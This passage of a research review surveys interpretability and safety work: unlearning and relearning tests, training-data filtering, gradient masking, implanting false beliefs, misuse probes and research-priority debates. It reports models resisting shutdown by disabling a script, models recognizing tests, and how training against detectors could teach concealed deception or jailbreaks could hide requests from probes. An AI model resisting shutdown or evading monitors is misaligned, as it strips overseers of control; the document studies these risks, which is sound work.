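Guo and colleagues found large differences between the edited models when they tested them with wording not used in training. In multiple-choice questions, only the models edited at the lookup layers reliably gave the new sport, beating the others by more than 40%. The researchers then retrained the models on the true sports of half the edited athletes. Models edited using causal tracing recovered up to 63% of the supposedly forgotten facts about the other half, while those edited at the lookup layers recovered only about 20%.

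Probes suggest that this was because the model still looked up the original sport, and the edits guided by tracing mainly changed how later layers extracted it. After those edits, a probe could still read the original sport in the early layers with almost 100% accuracy. Editing the lookup layers left the least trace of the original sport.

These results come from a narrow set of tests, and the relearning comparison covers only one task. The team couldn't make a fair comparison when it changed all the athletes in a sport together, because a model that relearns half of them can infer the other half. The CounterFact facts were too hard to relearn whichever weights the researchers edited, although the lookup edits still did best on paraphrases and multiple-choice questions. Changing the sports of 64 athletes is also much simpler than removing a practical skill that draws on thousands of connected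 facts, and even the best method left some of the original knowledge recoverable.

This does not contradict the findings of Hase and colleagues, who mainly measured whether a model gives the new answer. A model can do that while still storing the old answer, and Guo and colleagues measured whether the old answer survives. Similarly, there may be many ways to make a library book hard to find, such as removing its card from the catalogue, that leave the book on the shelf.

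The two studies also mean different things by localization. Hase and colleagues tested whether tracing could pick the best layer for each fact. They found that the choice of layer matters a great deal, and that always editing an early-to-middle MLP layer works better than following the tracing results. Guo and colleagues used one range of lookup layers for all the athletes. They agree that tracing is a poor guide, since their edits based on it often did no better than updating the whole model.

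So far, this is the clearest case of research on factual recall helping directly with a safety task. Earlier studies had distinguished looking up a fact from extracting it, and had used probes to find the layers where lookup happens. Guo's team borrowed both ideas, but did not need to know how the neurons in those layers perform the lookup.

### Keeping knowledge out of the training data

Researchers have often recovered knowledge that unlearning was supposed to remove. Fine-tuning a finished model may do little more than hide an ability. This matters most for open-weight models, because anyone can download and modify them. A company that keeps its model's weights private can at least control how people use the model.

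A developer could avoid the problem by never teaching the model the dangerous material. O'Brien and colleagues trained several models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens, with and without text related to biological threats. They had another language model extract keywords from about 24,000 documents on sensitive biology, then flagged any training document that contained at least two of the keywords. Their stronger filter removed every flagged document, about 8% of those in the main stage of training. For the final stage, a weaker version passed flagged documents to a small classifier, which returned nearly half of them to the training data. Running the classifier took 0.83% as much computation as training the model.

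The filtered models did about as well as the unfiltered one on tests of general ability. On the stricter biology test, which did not show the answer options, they did no better than chance. They stayed mostly ignorant of dangerous biology through 10,000 steps of further training on about 300 million tokens of relevant text, over ten times as much as the post-training safeguards could withstand. One of those safeguards, circuit breaking, trains a finished model to scramble its activations on harmful text. Even harmless fine-tuning on Wikipedia articles quickly undid circuit breaking, but it did not improve the filtered models' knowledge of dangerous biology.

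But a model that never learned a fact can still use it if someone supplies it in the prompt. When O'Brien and colleagues gave the filtered models the abstract of a relevant paper, the models answered questions about it well. Circuit breaking made this harder, so it complements filtering, but none of their defenses held up against further training combined with supplied information. They point out that the danger is limited when the information is easy to find, since an attacker could look it up without the model.

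Filtering also discards harmless text. *Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025) reports that the classifier from *Deep Ignorance* catches 98% of hazardous documents, but only 44% of the documents it flags are hazardous. A developer could make the filter less strict, but it would then miss more hazardous documents. Developers can filter without knowing where a model stores facts, but they need a reliable automated way to recognize dangerous text, because nobody can check billions of documents by hand.

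### Confining knowledge to chosen weights

If some dangerous text will always get past a filter, a developer might instead control where the model stores what it learns. Training calculates a gradient, which indicates how to change each weight to improve the model's predictions. *Gradient Routing* (2024) describes how to block parts of the gradient depending on the text, so that certain data can change only certain weights.

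Shilov and colleagues, a team from Anthropic and its fellowship program, developed a version called selective gradient masking. They reserved a small part of every layer for the knowledge they wanted to remove. In a model with 254 million parameters, trained on English Wikipedia, this was 1 of 32 attention heads and 64 of 4,096 MLP neurons. They then treated three kinds of text differently:

- On text labeled as biology, the model used all its weights, but only the reserved ones changed.
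- On a sample of text labeled as something else, they switched the reserved weights off, so that the rest of the model learned to work without them.
- On the remaining text, all the weights were active and free to change. Any biology that the labels had missed was in this group.

After training, they set the reserved weights to zero.

The method still works when many labels are missing. In an earlier experiment, Shilov and colleagues trained a model on children's stories in English and Spanish and tried to remove its knowledge of Spanish, deliberately leaving 144 million Spanish tokens unlabeled. After they deleted the reserved weights, the model knew only as much Spanish as an ordinary model would learn from about 965,000 tokens, less than 1% of the unlabeled Spanish. Once the reserved weights begin to handle Spanish, unlabeled Spanish text mostly changes those weights. The share that leaked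 into the rest of the model fell as model size increased from 8 million to 64 million parameters.

They measured how much biology text it took to bring the Wikipedia model's predictions on biology back to the level of a model trained on everything. They compared their method with filtering and RMU, an unlearning method that disrupts a finished model's activations on the unwanted subject.

| Method | Biology text needed for recovery |
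|---|---|
| RMU | 13 million tokens |
| Filtering out biology articles | 85 million tokens |
| Also filtering out medicine, chemistry and environment | 92 million tokens |
| Selective gradient masking | 92 million tokens |

The masked model also kept more knowledge of medicine, chemistry and the environment than the strictly filtered one. Training took about 5 to 6% more computation to reach the same general performance, which would be expensive for a frontier model. But a developer would get two models from a single run. The one with the reserved weights intact could go to trusted biologists, and everyone else would use the other.

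Shilov and colleagues present this as a proof of concept. Their models were thousands of times smaller than frontier systems, too small for a meaningful score on WMDP, so they measured how well the models predicted general biology text, which may not reflect dangerous abilities. The masked model was also slightly worse overall than the filtered ones, which may account for some of its resistance to relearning. When they compared it with a filtered model with the same general ability, the two relearned biology in much the same way in the later stages. The researchers expect that the masked model could still use information supplied in the prompt, as a filtered model can.

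Gradient masking depends on knowing where knowledge is stored, but the developer chooses that place in advance, so nobody has to find an existing fact or explain how the model retrieves it. The main drawback is that the developer has to decide what to confine before training, so this approach doesn't work on a model that already exists.

### Teaching a model something false

After filtering dangerous knowledge out of a model's training data, a developer could add false information in its place. O'Brien and colleagues tried this by having Claude rewrite documents about sensitive biology to make them wrong, then adding them to the training data. This gave no clear benefit over filtering, and often raised the filtered models' scores on the biology tests. The researchers suspect that the models learned enough biology vocabulary from the false documents to guess better. They had also altered each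 document separately, so the errors probably didn't form a consistent false account.

Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, had more success with a consistent story. For each false claim, they first wrote a description of a world in which it was true, with supporting details and consequences. They then tried three ways of getting Llama 3.3 70B to believe it:

- Prompting: they wrote 20 persuasive instructions and used the most effective one.
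- Localized editing: they broke the description into single-sentence claims and inserted them with AlphaEdit, a newer method of the same general kind as ROME.
- Training on synthetic documents: they generated 40,000 documents consistent with the claim, such as news articles and textbook passages, and fine-tuned the model on these along with 40,000 ordinary web pages.

The researchers tested 24 false claims, ranging from plausible recent events to the claim that gravity follows an inverse cube law. One was that cakes should bake at 450°F instead of the usual 350°F. Getting a model to repeat this is easy, so they also checked whether the claim affected related tasks. They asked for code to control a smart oven and for an estimate of a bakery's maintenance budget, which depends on how quickly hot ovens wear out. They also told the model that someone had trained it on something false, and had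 a second model argue with it over four turns.

Localized editing did badly throughout, often changing one statement or consequence without producing a coherent belief. Prompting worked on related tasks, but the model often gave up the belief under pressure. Training on synthetic documents produced beliefs that spread to related tasks, and the model usually kept them when given arguments against them. Making a reasoning model think for longer, up to about 1,200 tokens, had almost no effect on these beliefs.

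Claims that contradict basic knowledge were the exception. A model trained to treat the inverse cube law as true used it to solve physics problems but identified it as false when asked to criticize a text about it.

Slocum and colleagues also applied truth probes to the models' activations. After the models were trained on synthetic documents, an ordinary probe classified most of the false claims as true and the facts they replaced as false. The team then implanted 20 false and 20 true facts in a smaller model and trained a stricter probe to tell implanted falsehoods from true statements. This probe identified most of the falsehoods, but not the most plausible ones. That doesn't prove the model disbelieved the falsehoods the probe identified, because the probe may have detected the style of the synthetic documents, which contained more words for surprise than ordinary web pages do.

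This is evidence against relying on current localized editing to change what a model believes, at least when the belief has many parts. The comparison is somewhat unfair to AlphaEdit, which makes single-sentence changes but was given a whole story. It also doesn't settle whether localization is useful in general, because Guo and colleagues used a different technique, fine-tuning the lookup layers. But the method that worked best changed the model through its training text, without anyone choosing which layers would store the new belief.

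Implanting errors may also be a risky way to deal with dangerous knowledge. A model accepted false claims most completely when they contradicted little else it knew, so it may accept an error about well-established biology less completely, as with the inverse cube law. An error that took hold could mislead a doctor as easily as an attacker.

### Noticing when a model uses dangerous knowledge

Removal doesn't help when a developer wants to keep the knowledge for legitimate users, or when a user supplies the information. In these cases, a company can monitor the model during use, for example by running a probe on its activations that has been trained to detect misuse from examples of harmful and harmless conversations. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) reports that its researchers worked with a team at Google to add probes to deployed versions of Gemini.

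The main advantage of a linear probe is that it needs very little extra computation, because the model has already computed the activations. A probe that reads all *L* layers, with *d* numbers in each activation vector, takes about 2*Ld* operations per token. For a 27-billion-parameter model, *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) takes *L* as 46 and *d* as 4,096 and gets about 377,000 operations. Running the model itself takes roughly two operations per parameter, or 54 billion per token, so the probe adds less than a thousandth of one percent. Even a small separate classifier needs several orders of magnitude more computation than the probe.

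*Constitutional Classifiers++* tested probes on requests about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The researchers set the threshold so that the probes would refuse 0.1% of conversations in WildChat, a collection of real exchanges with chatbots. This limit is ten times stricter than the 1% usually allowed for lie detectors. At this setting, the probes stopped jailbreaks about as well as language models fine-tuned to screen conversations. But the jailbreaks came from a fixed collection, so the result doesn't show how well a probe would work against someone who kept adjusting an attack to get past it.

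Even a false-positive rate of 0.1% causes many false alarms when real misuse is rare. Suppose that 1 conversation in 100,000 is a serious attempt to build a weapon and the probe catches 90% of them. In a million conversations, it would correctly flag 9 and wrongly flag about 1,000, so fewer than 1% of its alarms would be real. A company could still use the probe to decide which conversations should get a slower and more expensive check. This would cut the number to examine from a million to about a thousand.

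Misuse probes do not depend on localization. Those in *Constitutional Classifiers++* did worse when they read fewer layers, so narrowing down where the relevant information was did not help. The probes also do not target fact lookup. They learn to distinguish harmful conversations from harmless ones, whether the dangerous information comes from the model's weights or from a document in the prompt, so in principle they could cover the main gap left by data filtering.

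It is less clear how much such a probe adds to what the model already does. A model trained for safety refuses many harmful requests, and a monitor can use the model's probability of beginning a reply with a refusal as a signal. *Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Models Own Behaviour* (2026) argues that monitors based on activations do no better than such behavior at the same rate of false alarms. The study also illustrates that an impressive training result can mean little. With 100 examples of each kind, its probes reached an AUROC of about 1 in cross-validation (tests on examples held out from the training data) at every setting the researchers tried.

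The two findings are compatible, because *Constitutional Classifiers++* compared probes with other classifiers, not with the model's tendency to refuse. But a company needs a monitor most when a jailbreak has stopped the model from refusing. The jailbreak might also hide the request from the probe, just as backdoor triggers can make activations for a harmful request resemble those for a harmless one. The most useful test of a misuse probe is therefore how many harmful conversations it catches among those the model failed to refuse.

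## How to divide research effort

Research on factual recall has helped with safety in a few places. Guo and colleagues removed facts from models more thoroughly by editing the layers that look them up, and Ferrando and colleagues knew from earlier studies which token to examine for signs that a model recognizes a name. But researchers could spend the same time on lie detectors or audits, so they have to compare the benefits of studying recall with those of the best alternative.

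Some of the benefits are indirect. Work on recall can transfer to safety through three channels:

- findings, such as the fact that a model gathers what it knows about a person at the last token of the name
- tools, including datasets and ways of training probes
- skills that people learn on one problem and take to another

Recall research can also show that a goal is out of reach. That result doesn't carry over to other problems, but it lets other researchers stop pursuing the goal.

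### What the study of recall has passed on

The most influential finding may be that MLP layers work like a key-value memory. *Interpretability Can Be Actionable*, by Orgad, Barez and colleagues, credits a 2021 paper by Mor Geva, who is also one of Orgad's coauthors, and others with pointing researchers toward localizing and editing knowledge. Orgad and colleagues want the field to judge interpretability by the decisions it leads people to make outside the field. The 2021 paper recommended no such decision, but ROME and later editing methods built on it. The benefit for safety has been modest, since localized editing did badly in Slocum's tests and Guo's team used a different technique.

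Nanda's team at Google DeepMind supervised the study of known and unknown names by Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025), the team writes that the study was more valuable as evidence that sparse autoencoders can help researchers discover things they weren't looking for than for what it revealed about hallucination.

Nanda has singled out two techniques from Fact Finding, his team's attempt to explain how Pythia looks up athletes' sports. One uses probes to distinguish layers where information first appears from layers that only amplify it. The other builds a probe from an attention head's own weights, so it needs no training data. He thinks both are widely useful, but he has seen little work that builds on the project beyond a few scattered examples, of which Guo's study is one.

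The skills researchers gain are the hardest benefit of recall research to assess. Google DeepMind lists several skills that interpretability researchers can bring to safety, including experience with model internals and the habit of testing rival explanations of a model's behavior. People who studied recall surely practiced these, but they could have practiced them while auditing a model and made progress on safety at the same time.

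Nanda values Fact Finding most for its negative result. He still thinks starting the project was a good idea, although it took much longer than it should have. The project and other evidence persuaded him to give up on full reverse-engineering, and he believes his later research was better for it. He is less sure that the project influenced anyone outside his circle. But it took 6 to 7 person-months, so if it led even one researcher to drop a similar year-long project, it saved more time than it took.

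Giving up on explaining fact storage because of Fact Finding saves effort only if the abandoned project would have failed. Garcia and colleagues have since shown that people can design a compact memory for arbitrary facts and explain how it works, so someone who gave up because of Fact Finding may have done so too early.

### Starting from a safety problem

In *A Pragmatic Vision*, published in December 2025, Nanda's team announced that complete reverse-engineering was no longer its main goal. A focused project now starts from a "North Star", an intermediate goal that would help society prepare for artificial general intelligence (AI that matches people at most intellectual work). The team then looks for a proxy task on which success would convince the researchers that they had moved closer to the North Star. For example, if the North Star is to identify hidden goals in powerful systems,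 the proxy task could be the auditing game.

The researchers then try the simplest methods first, such as prompting, reading the model's written reasoning, steering and probing. They develop more complicated methods only if these fail. In one project, they gave Gemini 2.5 Pro a series of math problems and told it that it would be shut down before it finished them all. The model could prevent this by disabling a script, and it sometimes did so even when explicitly asked to allow the shutdown. The researchers read the model's reasoning and found that this behavior, which looked like self-preservation, came from confusion over two conflicting instructions. Once they told the model that the shutdown took priority, it always complied.

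The project took little effort and needed no access to the model's activations. Its conclusion may not hold for other models, because the research group Palisade found that some of OpenAI's Codex models occasionally resist shutdown even with the clearer instruction. The method works only if a model's written reasoning reflects what drives its behavior.

The team changed course partly because current models do things worth studying that older ones did not, such as recognizing when they are being tested. Progress toward complete explanations had also disappointed the team. Sparse autoencoders still rebuild activations with significant errors. When researchers disable one part of a model, other parts often compensate, which hides what the disabled part was doing.

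The Google DeepMind team thinks some of the field should do basic science guided by curiosity, though its members disagree about how much. It argues only that the next researcher to choose a topic should probably choose a more practical one. For people who expect future AI to differ greatly from today's, it suggests topics that have stayed relevant for years and across different kinds of network, such as superposition. Recall would seem to qualify, since Nanda's team chose to study it as an example of computation in superposition. But the Google DeepMind team holds work on tiny models to a higher standard, and it recommends pausing after about two weeks to check whether an exploratory project is making progress.

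### A year of work on sparse autoencoders

The team's main evidence for proxy tasks is its own experience with sparse autoencoders (SAEs), which it studied for much of 2024. It measured progress by how accurately an SAE could rebuild a model's activations from a small number of features. The scores improved, but nobody knew how a given score related to what an SAE could be used for. The researchers now think they would have learned much faster by testing SAEs on practical tasks.

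Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2025) tried to detect prompts in which a user wants help with something harmful. They compared an ordinary linear probe, which can use everything in an activation vector, with probes limited to a few SAE features. They expected the limited probes to do better on unfamiliar prompts, because a probe with few features should be less likely to learn accidental patterns in its training data.

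The probes were trained on 4,046 prompts, using activations from one layer of a Gemma 2 chat model with 9 billion parameters. They were then tested on 3,850 prompts from other datasets, some of which contained jailbreaks absent from the training data. Some harmless prompts also looked harmful, such as a request to repeat a dangerous question in capital letters.

| Probe | Familiar prompts | Unfamiliar prompts |
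|---|---|---|
| Linear probe on activations | AUROC of 1.0 | AUROC of 0.999 |
| About 20 SAE features | Nearly perfect | Distinctly worse |
| One SAE feature | Could not fit the training data | Worse than the linear probe |

The researchers had predicted the opposite. Training the SAEs further on chat data closed only about half the gap. They also trained a linear probe on the SAE's reconstructions of the activations. It scored about 0.04 to 0.05 lower on unfamiliar prompts than a probe trained on the original activations, so the SAE had discarded some of the relevant information.

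SAEs did help the researchers find a flaw in the dataset. Only the harmless examples contained questions, so an SAE feature for question marks separated them from the harmful ones. The researchers corrected this before the final comparison, so the linear probe's success was partly due to the SAE. But they could probably have found the flaw without it, since Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) found in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* that simple methods can identify this kind of flaw about as well.

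Other work supports the team's doubts about its old measure of progress. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) describes a test on artificial data, where the researchers knew every true feature. Three of the four types of SAE recovered only 7 to 9% of the features while accounting for about 71% of the variance. Real activations may behave differently, but the result is a reason for caution about the dictionaries for Claude 3 Sonnet, which accounted for a similar share of the variance.

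Nanda's team now gives SAEs lower priority but still uses them to explore unexplained behavior. Marks, whose team built the auditing game, thinks the probing experiment tested the wrong thing. He argues that even a perfect list of a model's features might not produce a probe that generalizes better. He also doesn't count a linear probe as interpretability if it serves only as a classifier, because nobody learns anything about the model from it. When such a probe performs best, he takes this to show that the task didn't need interpretability.

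His objection is fair if the question is whether SAEs find a model's real features. It matters less for deciding how to spend research time, because a company that wants to catch harmful requests can use the linear probe either way.

### The case for full understanding

A few days after *A Pragmatic Vision*, Leo Gao, a researcher at OpenAI, published *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*. Speaking for himself rather than his team, he defends the goal of understanding networks completely.

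Gao compares the choice to two ways of fixing a computer program. One is to run the program many times, printing a few different values each time. Each run reveals a little, and the resulting picture may be misleading. The other is to use a debugger, which shows the program's internal state directly and can expose several wrong assumptions at once. Similarly, a scheming model may behave exactly like one that isn't scheming, and a detailed view of the mechanism could distinguish them when more behavioral tests would not.

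He also wants knowledge that will outlast current models. If developers know why a safety method works, they have a better idea of which changes would break it. Otherwise they are like someone who fixes a program by changing settings at random until the problem goes away.

Gao argues that researchers can measure progress toward "full understanding" without a precise definition, although critics often complain that the term is too vague to measure. For instance, researchers can replace a feature's activations with the values its written explanation predicts, then check how much worse the model performs. They can also disable everything outside a proposed circuit and check whether the behavior remains. Every existing method scores zero on the strictest tests he knows of, so researchers have to use weaker ones for now.

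He presents this as room for improvement. It also means that researchers can't yet use the strictest tests to judge which of two methods is closer to success.

Gao's best evidence is a comparison of two circuits. In 2022, researchers explained a simple behavior in a small model with a circuit of more than two dozen attention heads. The heads have 64 channels each, or over 1,500 in total, and the explanation left out the MLP layers. Gao's team has since explained behaviors of similar complexity using about half a dozen channels and neurons. But it did so by training new models with very few connections, which are easier to interpret. He expects that researchers could adapt the technique to existing models, and he hopes they could learn how to build an understandable GPT-2 from a fully understood version of GPT-1, OpenAI's 2018 language model.

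Like the Hebbian memory, these sparse models are explainable by design, so they don't solve the problem that defeated Nanda's team.

A reader of Gao's essay doubted that the goal is achievable, because a model contains more detail than any person could hold in mind. By one estimate, an explanation of a trillion-parameter model would fill at least 200,000 pages even if it were a thousand times shorter than the model. A person could look up only the details a question required, but would still need to know that nothing elsewhere in the model made the answer wrong. The reader saw little reason to call the work ambitious rather than pragmatic if researchers settle for answers that are merely more reliable. The reader still wanted most of this research to continue, partly because it seems more likely to apply to future systems.

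### When optimizing against a detector teaches concealment

Another reader defended Gao's position by pointing out that when developers use a detector's output to change a model, they create pressure for the model to hide whatever the detector reads.

Suppose a company trains 100 versions of a model, of which 20 are deceptive, and rejects every version that its detector flags. If the detector catches 90% of the deceptive versions and flags no honest ones, 82 versions remain, and 2 of those are deceptive. The share of deceptive versions has fallen from 20% to about 2.4%, but the detector can't help find the last 2 because it has already missed them.

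The problem is worse if the company trains a model directly to lower its detector score. The model could learn to stop deceiving people, or it could learn to deceive them in a way the detector doesn't pick up. Both would lower the score, so the company couldn't tell from the score which one had happened. A third reader thought a sufficiently capable model might encrypt its thoughts, which would make them unreadable to a detector.

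If developers fully understood a model, they might be able to find the cause of any deception and correct it, so they would have less need to train against a score. Deception might also be harder to hide from a complete explanation than from a single probe. Both claims are plausible, but nobody has a complete explanation to test them on.

Google DeepMind describes networks as having a clear structure that drives most behavior, plus a long tail of messy rules of thumb that also affect performance. The team is willing to ignore this tail or limit its influence. That seems reasonable as long as training doesn't push deception into the tail, but training a model against detectors that read only the clear structure might do that. Nobody can interpret the tail, which includes memorized associations, so this worry gives some support to work on recall.

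### Curiosity and its critics

Some readers of *A Pragmatic Vision* objected to its method of choosing research. Richard Ngo, an AI safety researcher, argued that asking how a project will have an impact within ten years steers people away from important discoveries. He pointed out that Newton and Darwin could hardly have predicted how their theories would change the world before developing them. He regards mechanistic interpretability as one of only two areas of AI safety that seem reliably beneficial, and worries that a generation of researchers has stopped trying to understand intelligence at all.

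Rohin Shah, a colleague of Nanda's, replied that most progress comes from modest improvements, and that these could substantially reduce the risk from AI. Another reader noted that curiosity had also driven much of the progress in AI that now worries people.

Newton and Darwin are weak evidence about how to choose a project, because nobody remembers the curious people who found nothing. A better example for Ngo's side comes from *A Pragmatic Vision* itself. Jack Lindsey's group at Anthropic, which suppressed Claude Sonnet 4.5's recognition that it was being tested, began by wondering what would happen if they steered the model toward thinking it was in real use. Lindsey finds objective tasks useful for confirming a result at the end, but not much help along the way. Nanda's team agrees that this approach works for Lindsey's group, and credits the group's unusually good judgment and early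 access to new models. Even so, the group was curious about a current model, and its question had an obvious connection to safety, unlike the question of how Pythia stores which sports athletes play.

Another criticism is that practical measures eventually displace understanding. *The pragmatic interpretability trap* gives natural language autoencoders as an example. Nobody can trace which part of an activation led to a given explanation, and the explanation may describe thoughts the model never had. But these tools helped agents win the auditing game, and researchers can use other methods to check any suspicion the tools raise.

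Dan Hendrycks, a longtime skeptic of mechanistic interpretability, thinks its failure was entirely foreseeable. He left it off a list of unsolved safety problems he published in 2021, and he blames the field's long dominance partly on excessive admiration for Olah. His criticism of how the field divided its effort has some merit, since many people worked on SAEs before anyone had compared them carefully with simpler methods. But he was predicting the failure of attempts to explain networks from the bottom up. The disappointing results of those attempts aren't evidence against probes or steering, which have worked without such an explanation.

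*Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* (Potts, 2025) takes a position between these. Potts supports the field but could not name a clear case in which it had made AI safer. When a version of GPT-4o began flattering users excessively, people noticed from its behavior, and OpenAI fixed it by changing the training and the system prompt. If his reputation depended on a model's safety, Potts would rely mainly on large teams trying to make it misbehave. He would also invest seriously in interpretability for the long term, because he expects behavioral tests to fail eventually. He wrote this in August 2025, before Anthropic published its audit of Sonnet 4.5, which comes closer to the success he was looking for.

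### A break-even calculation

A simple calculation shows what the two camps would have to believe. Suppose that a certain amount of effort would produce safety benefits worth *t* if researchers spent it on targeted work. The same effort on recall would produce by-products worth *b*, such as tools and skills, whether or not it succeeded. It would also have a probability *p* of leading to full understanding in time to matter, which would be worth *V*. Recall is the better choice if

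*b* + *pV* > *t*

which means that *p* has to be greater than (*t* − *b*) / *V*.

If targeted work yields 5 units, the by-products of recall are worth 1, and full success would be worth 100, then recall pays only if its chance of success is above (5 − 1) / 100, or 4%. These numbers are invented, and changing them moves the threshold a great deal:

| Value of targeted work | By-products of recall | Value of full success | Chance of success needed |
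|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1 | 100 | 4% |
| 5 | 3 | 100 | 2% |
| 10 | 1 | 100 | 9% |
| 5 | 1 | 20 | 20% |
| 5 | 1 | 1,000 | 0.4% |
| 2 | 1 | 100 | 1% |

The probability of success is the hardest number to agree on. Gao concedes that full understanding may be impossible, and Nanda's team can't rule out that it would work with enough time. Both statements are compatible with a chance of 1% or 10%. The value of extra effort also depends on how much it raises that chance. If other people already have a 10% chance of succeeding and one more project raises it to 11%, that project should get credit for only the added percentage point. Explaining recall would be only one part of explaining a whole model, so its share of the credit should be smaller still.

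Success also has to come in time. In *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025), Amodei, who runs Anthropic, bet strongly that interpretability would become a reliable way to diagnose problems in very advanced models within 5 to 10 years, or between 2030 and 2035. But he also thought that AI systems comparable to a "country of geniuses" could arrive in 2026 or 2027. On these dates, interpretability would be at least three years late. Amodei proposed to close the gap by investing more in the field and by restricting chip exports to China, which he thought could give democracies a lead of one or two years to use for safety work. He also stressed that partial progress would help, which is a reason to count it as well as complete success.

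Anthropic aimed for interpretability to reliably detect most model problems by 2027. The results on AuditBench suggest the goal is still some way off.

People also disagree about how much full success would be worth. Gao thinks few research bets could have a bigger payoff. Marks doubts that exhaustive, highly accurate explanations would be much more useful than vague ones. He reasons that if interpretability will ever be useful, rough versions should already be useful. He attributes only about 35% of interpretability's expected value to finding problems that nobody anticipated. He thinks most of the rest comes from cases where researchers know what they want to remove but can't collect examples that isolate it. If he is right, *V* might be closer to 20 than to 100, and research on recall would need a 20% chance of success.

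The value of targeted work is no more certain. The threat of concealment limits how far developers can rely on detectors, and Ngo isn't confident that most practical safety work does any good on balance. Targeted work should also become less valuable per project as more people take it up, because they will choose the most promising projects first. This is a reason to divide effort between the two kinds of research. If targeted work is worth 5 units per project, recall research needs a 4% chance of success to match it, but if crowding reduced the value of targeted work to 2 units, a 1% chance would be enough.

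The calculation so far assumes that researchers have to commit all their effort in advance. Suppose recall has only a 2% chance of success, so that its expected value is 1 + 2 = 3 units, less than the 5 from targeted work. Now suppose that a pilot project using a tenth of the effort would expose 80% of attempts as hopeless and leave a 10% chance of success in the remaining 20%. Researchers could switch to targeted work whenever the pilot failed. The expected value would be

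0.1 + 0.8 × (0.9 × 5) + 0.2 × (0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 100) ≈ 5.9

The first term is the by-products of the pilot, the second is the targeted work that follows a failed pilot, and the third is the full attempt that follows a successful one. A long shot that isn't worth the full effort can therefore be worth a pilot. This is the best argument for giving recall a small share of research effort, and it also supports checking progress early and being willing to stop. The argument depends on how informative a pilot is. Fact Finding took half a year of work to reach a conclusion that was still uncertain.

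### Automated researchers and unreadable reasoning

Full explanation would take an enormous amount of repetitive work, which is one reason to expect AI systems to make it more feasible. A supporter of Gao's position gave this as one reason full explanation could still succeed in time. *interpretability will not reliably find deceptive ai* is more pessimistic about detecting deception with any method, but leaves open the possibility that automated researchers could make the necessary breakthroughs.

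AI systems can do targeted work as well as recall research, so automation doesn't necessarily favor recall. Agents already carry out audits, as in AuditBench. If automation halved the human effort needed for recall and did nothing for targeted work, the effort spent on recall could have produced only 2.5 units elsewhere, and the break-even chance would fall from 4% to 1.5%. If it halved the effort needed for both, the break-even chance would stay at 4%.

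Automation would probably help most where a computer can score the results, as with Gao's tests of features and circuits. But an automated researcher that tries thousands of methods is likely to find some that score well without explaining anything. Nanda's team gives the same warning about proxy tasks, using the example of a lie detector that catches only models that write down their intention to lie.

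Factual recall would be useful for testing automated researchers. People could give them a network like Garcia's, where it is known which facts the network stores and how it stores them, and see whether they explain it correctly. This would be a better use of human effort now than labeling features, which AI systems may soon do far more cheaply. Even with automated labeling, researchers would need a new method for extracting the facts from the weights. They would also need some way to trust the explanations, especially if the system writing them resembled the one being studied.

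The other possible change is in the written reasoning that many models produce before they answer. Simple methods depend heavily on this reasoning. Researchers used it to explain Gemini's resistance to shutdown, and in Cooney's tests it revealed trained lies better than any probe did. If future models wrote down less of their reasoning, or did more of it in vectors that people can't read, some of the easiest targeted work would stop being useful.

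In the break-even calculation, this would reduce the value of targeted work. If that value fell from 5 units to 3, the threshold for recall would drop from 4% to 2%. But the same change would make probes, activation oracles and other ways of reading a model's internals more valuable, and these are also targeted methods. Google DeepMind considers detecting deception in vector-based reasoning extremely important, though it doubts that anyone can study it productively before knowing what such models will look like. A developer that could no longer read a model's reasoning would need a working replacement soon, which an explanation of how the model looks up facts would not provide.
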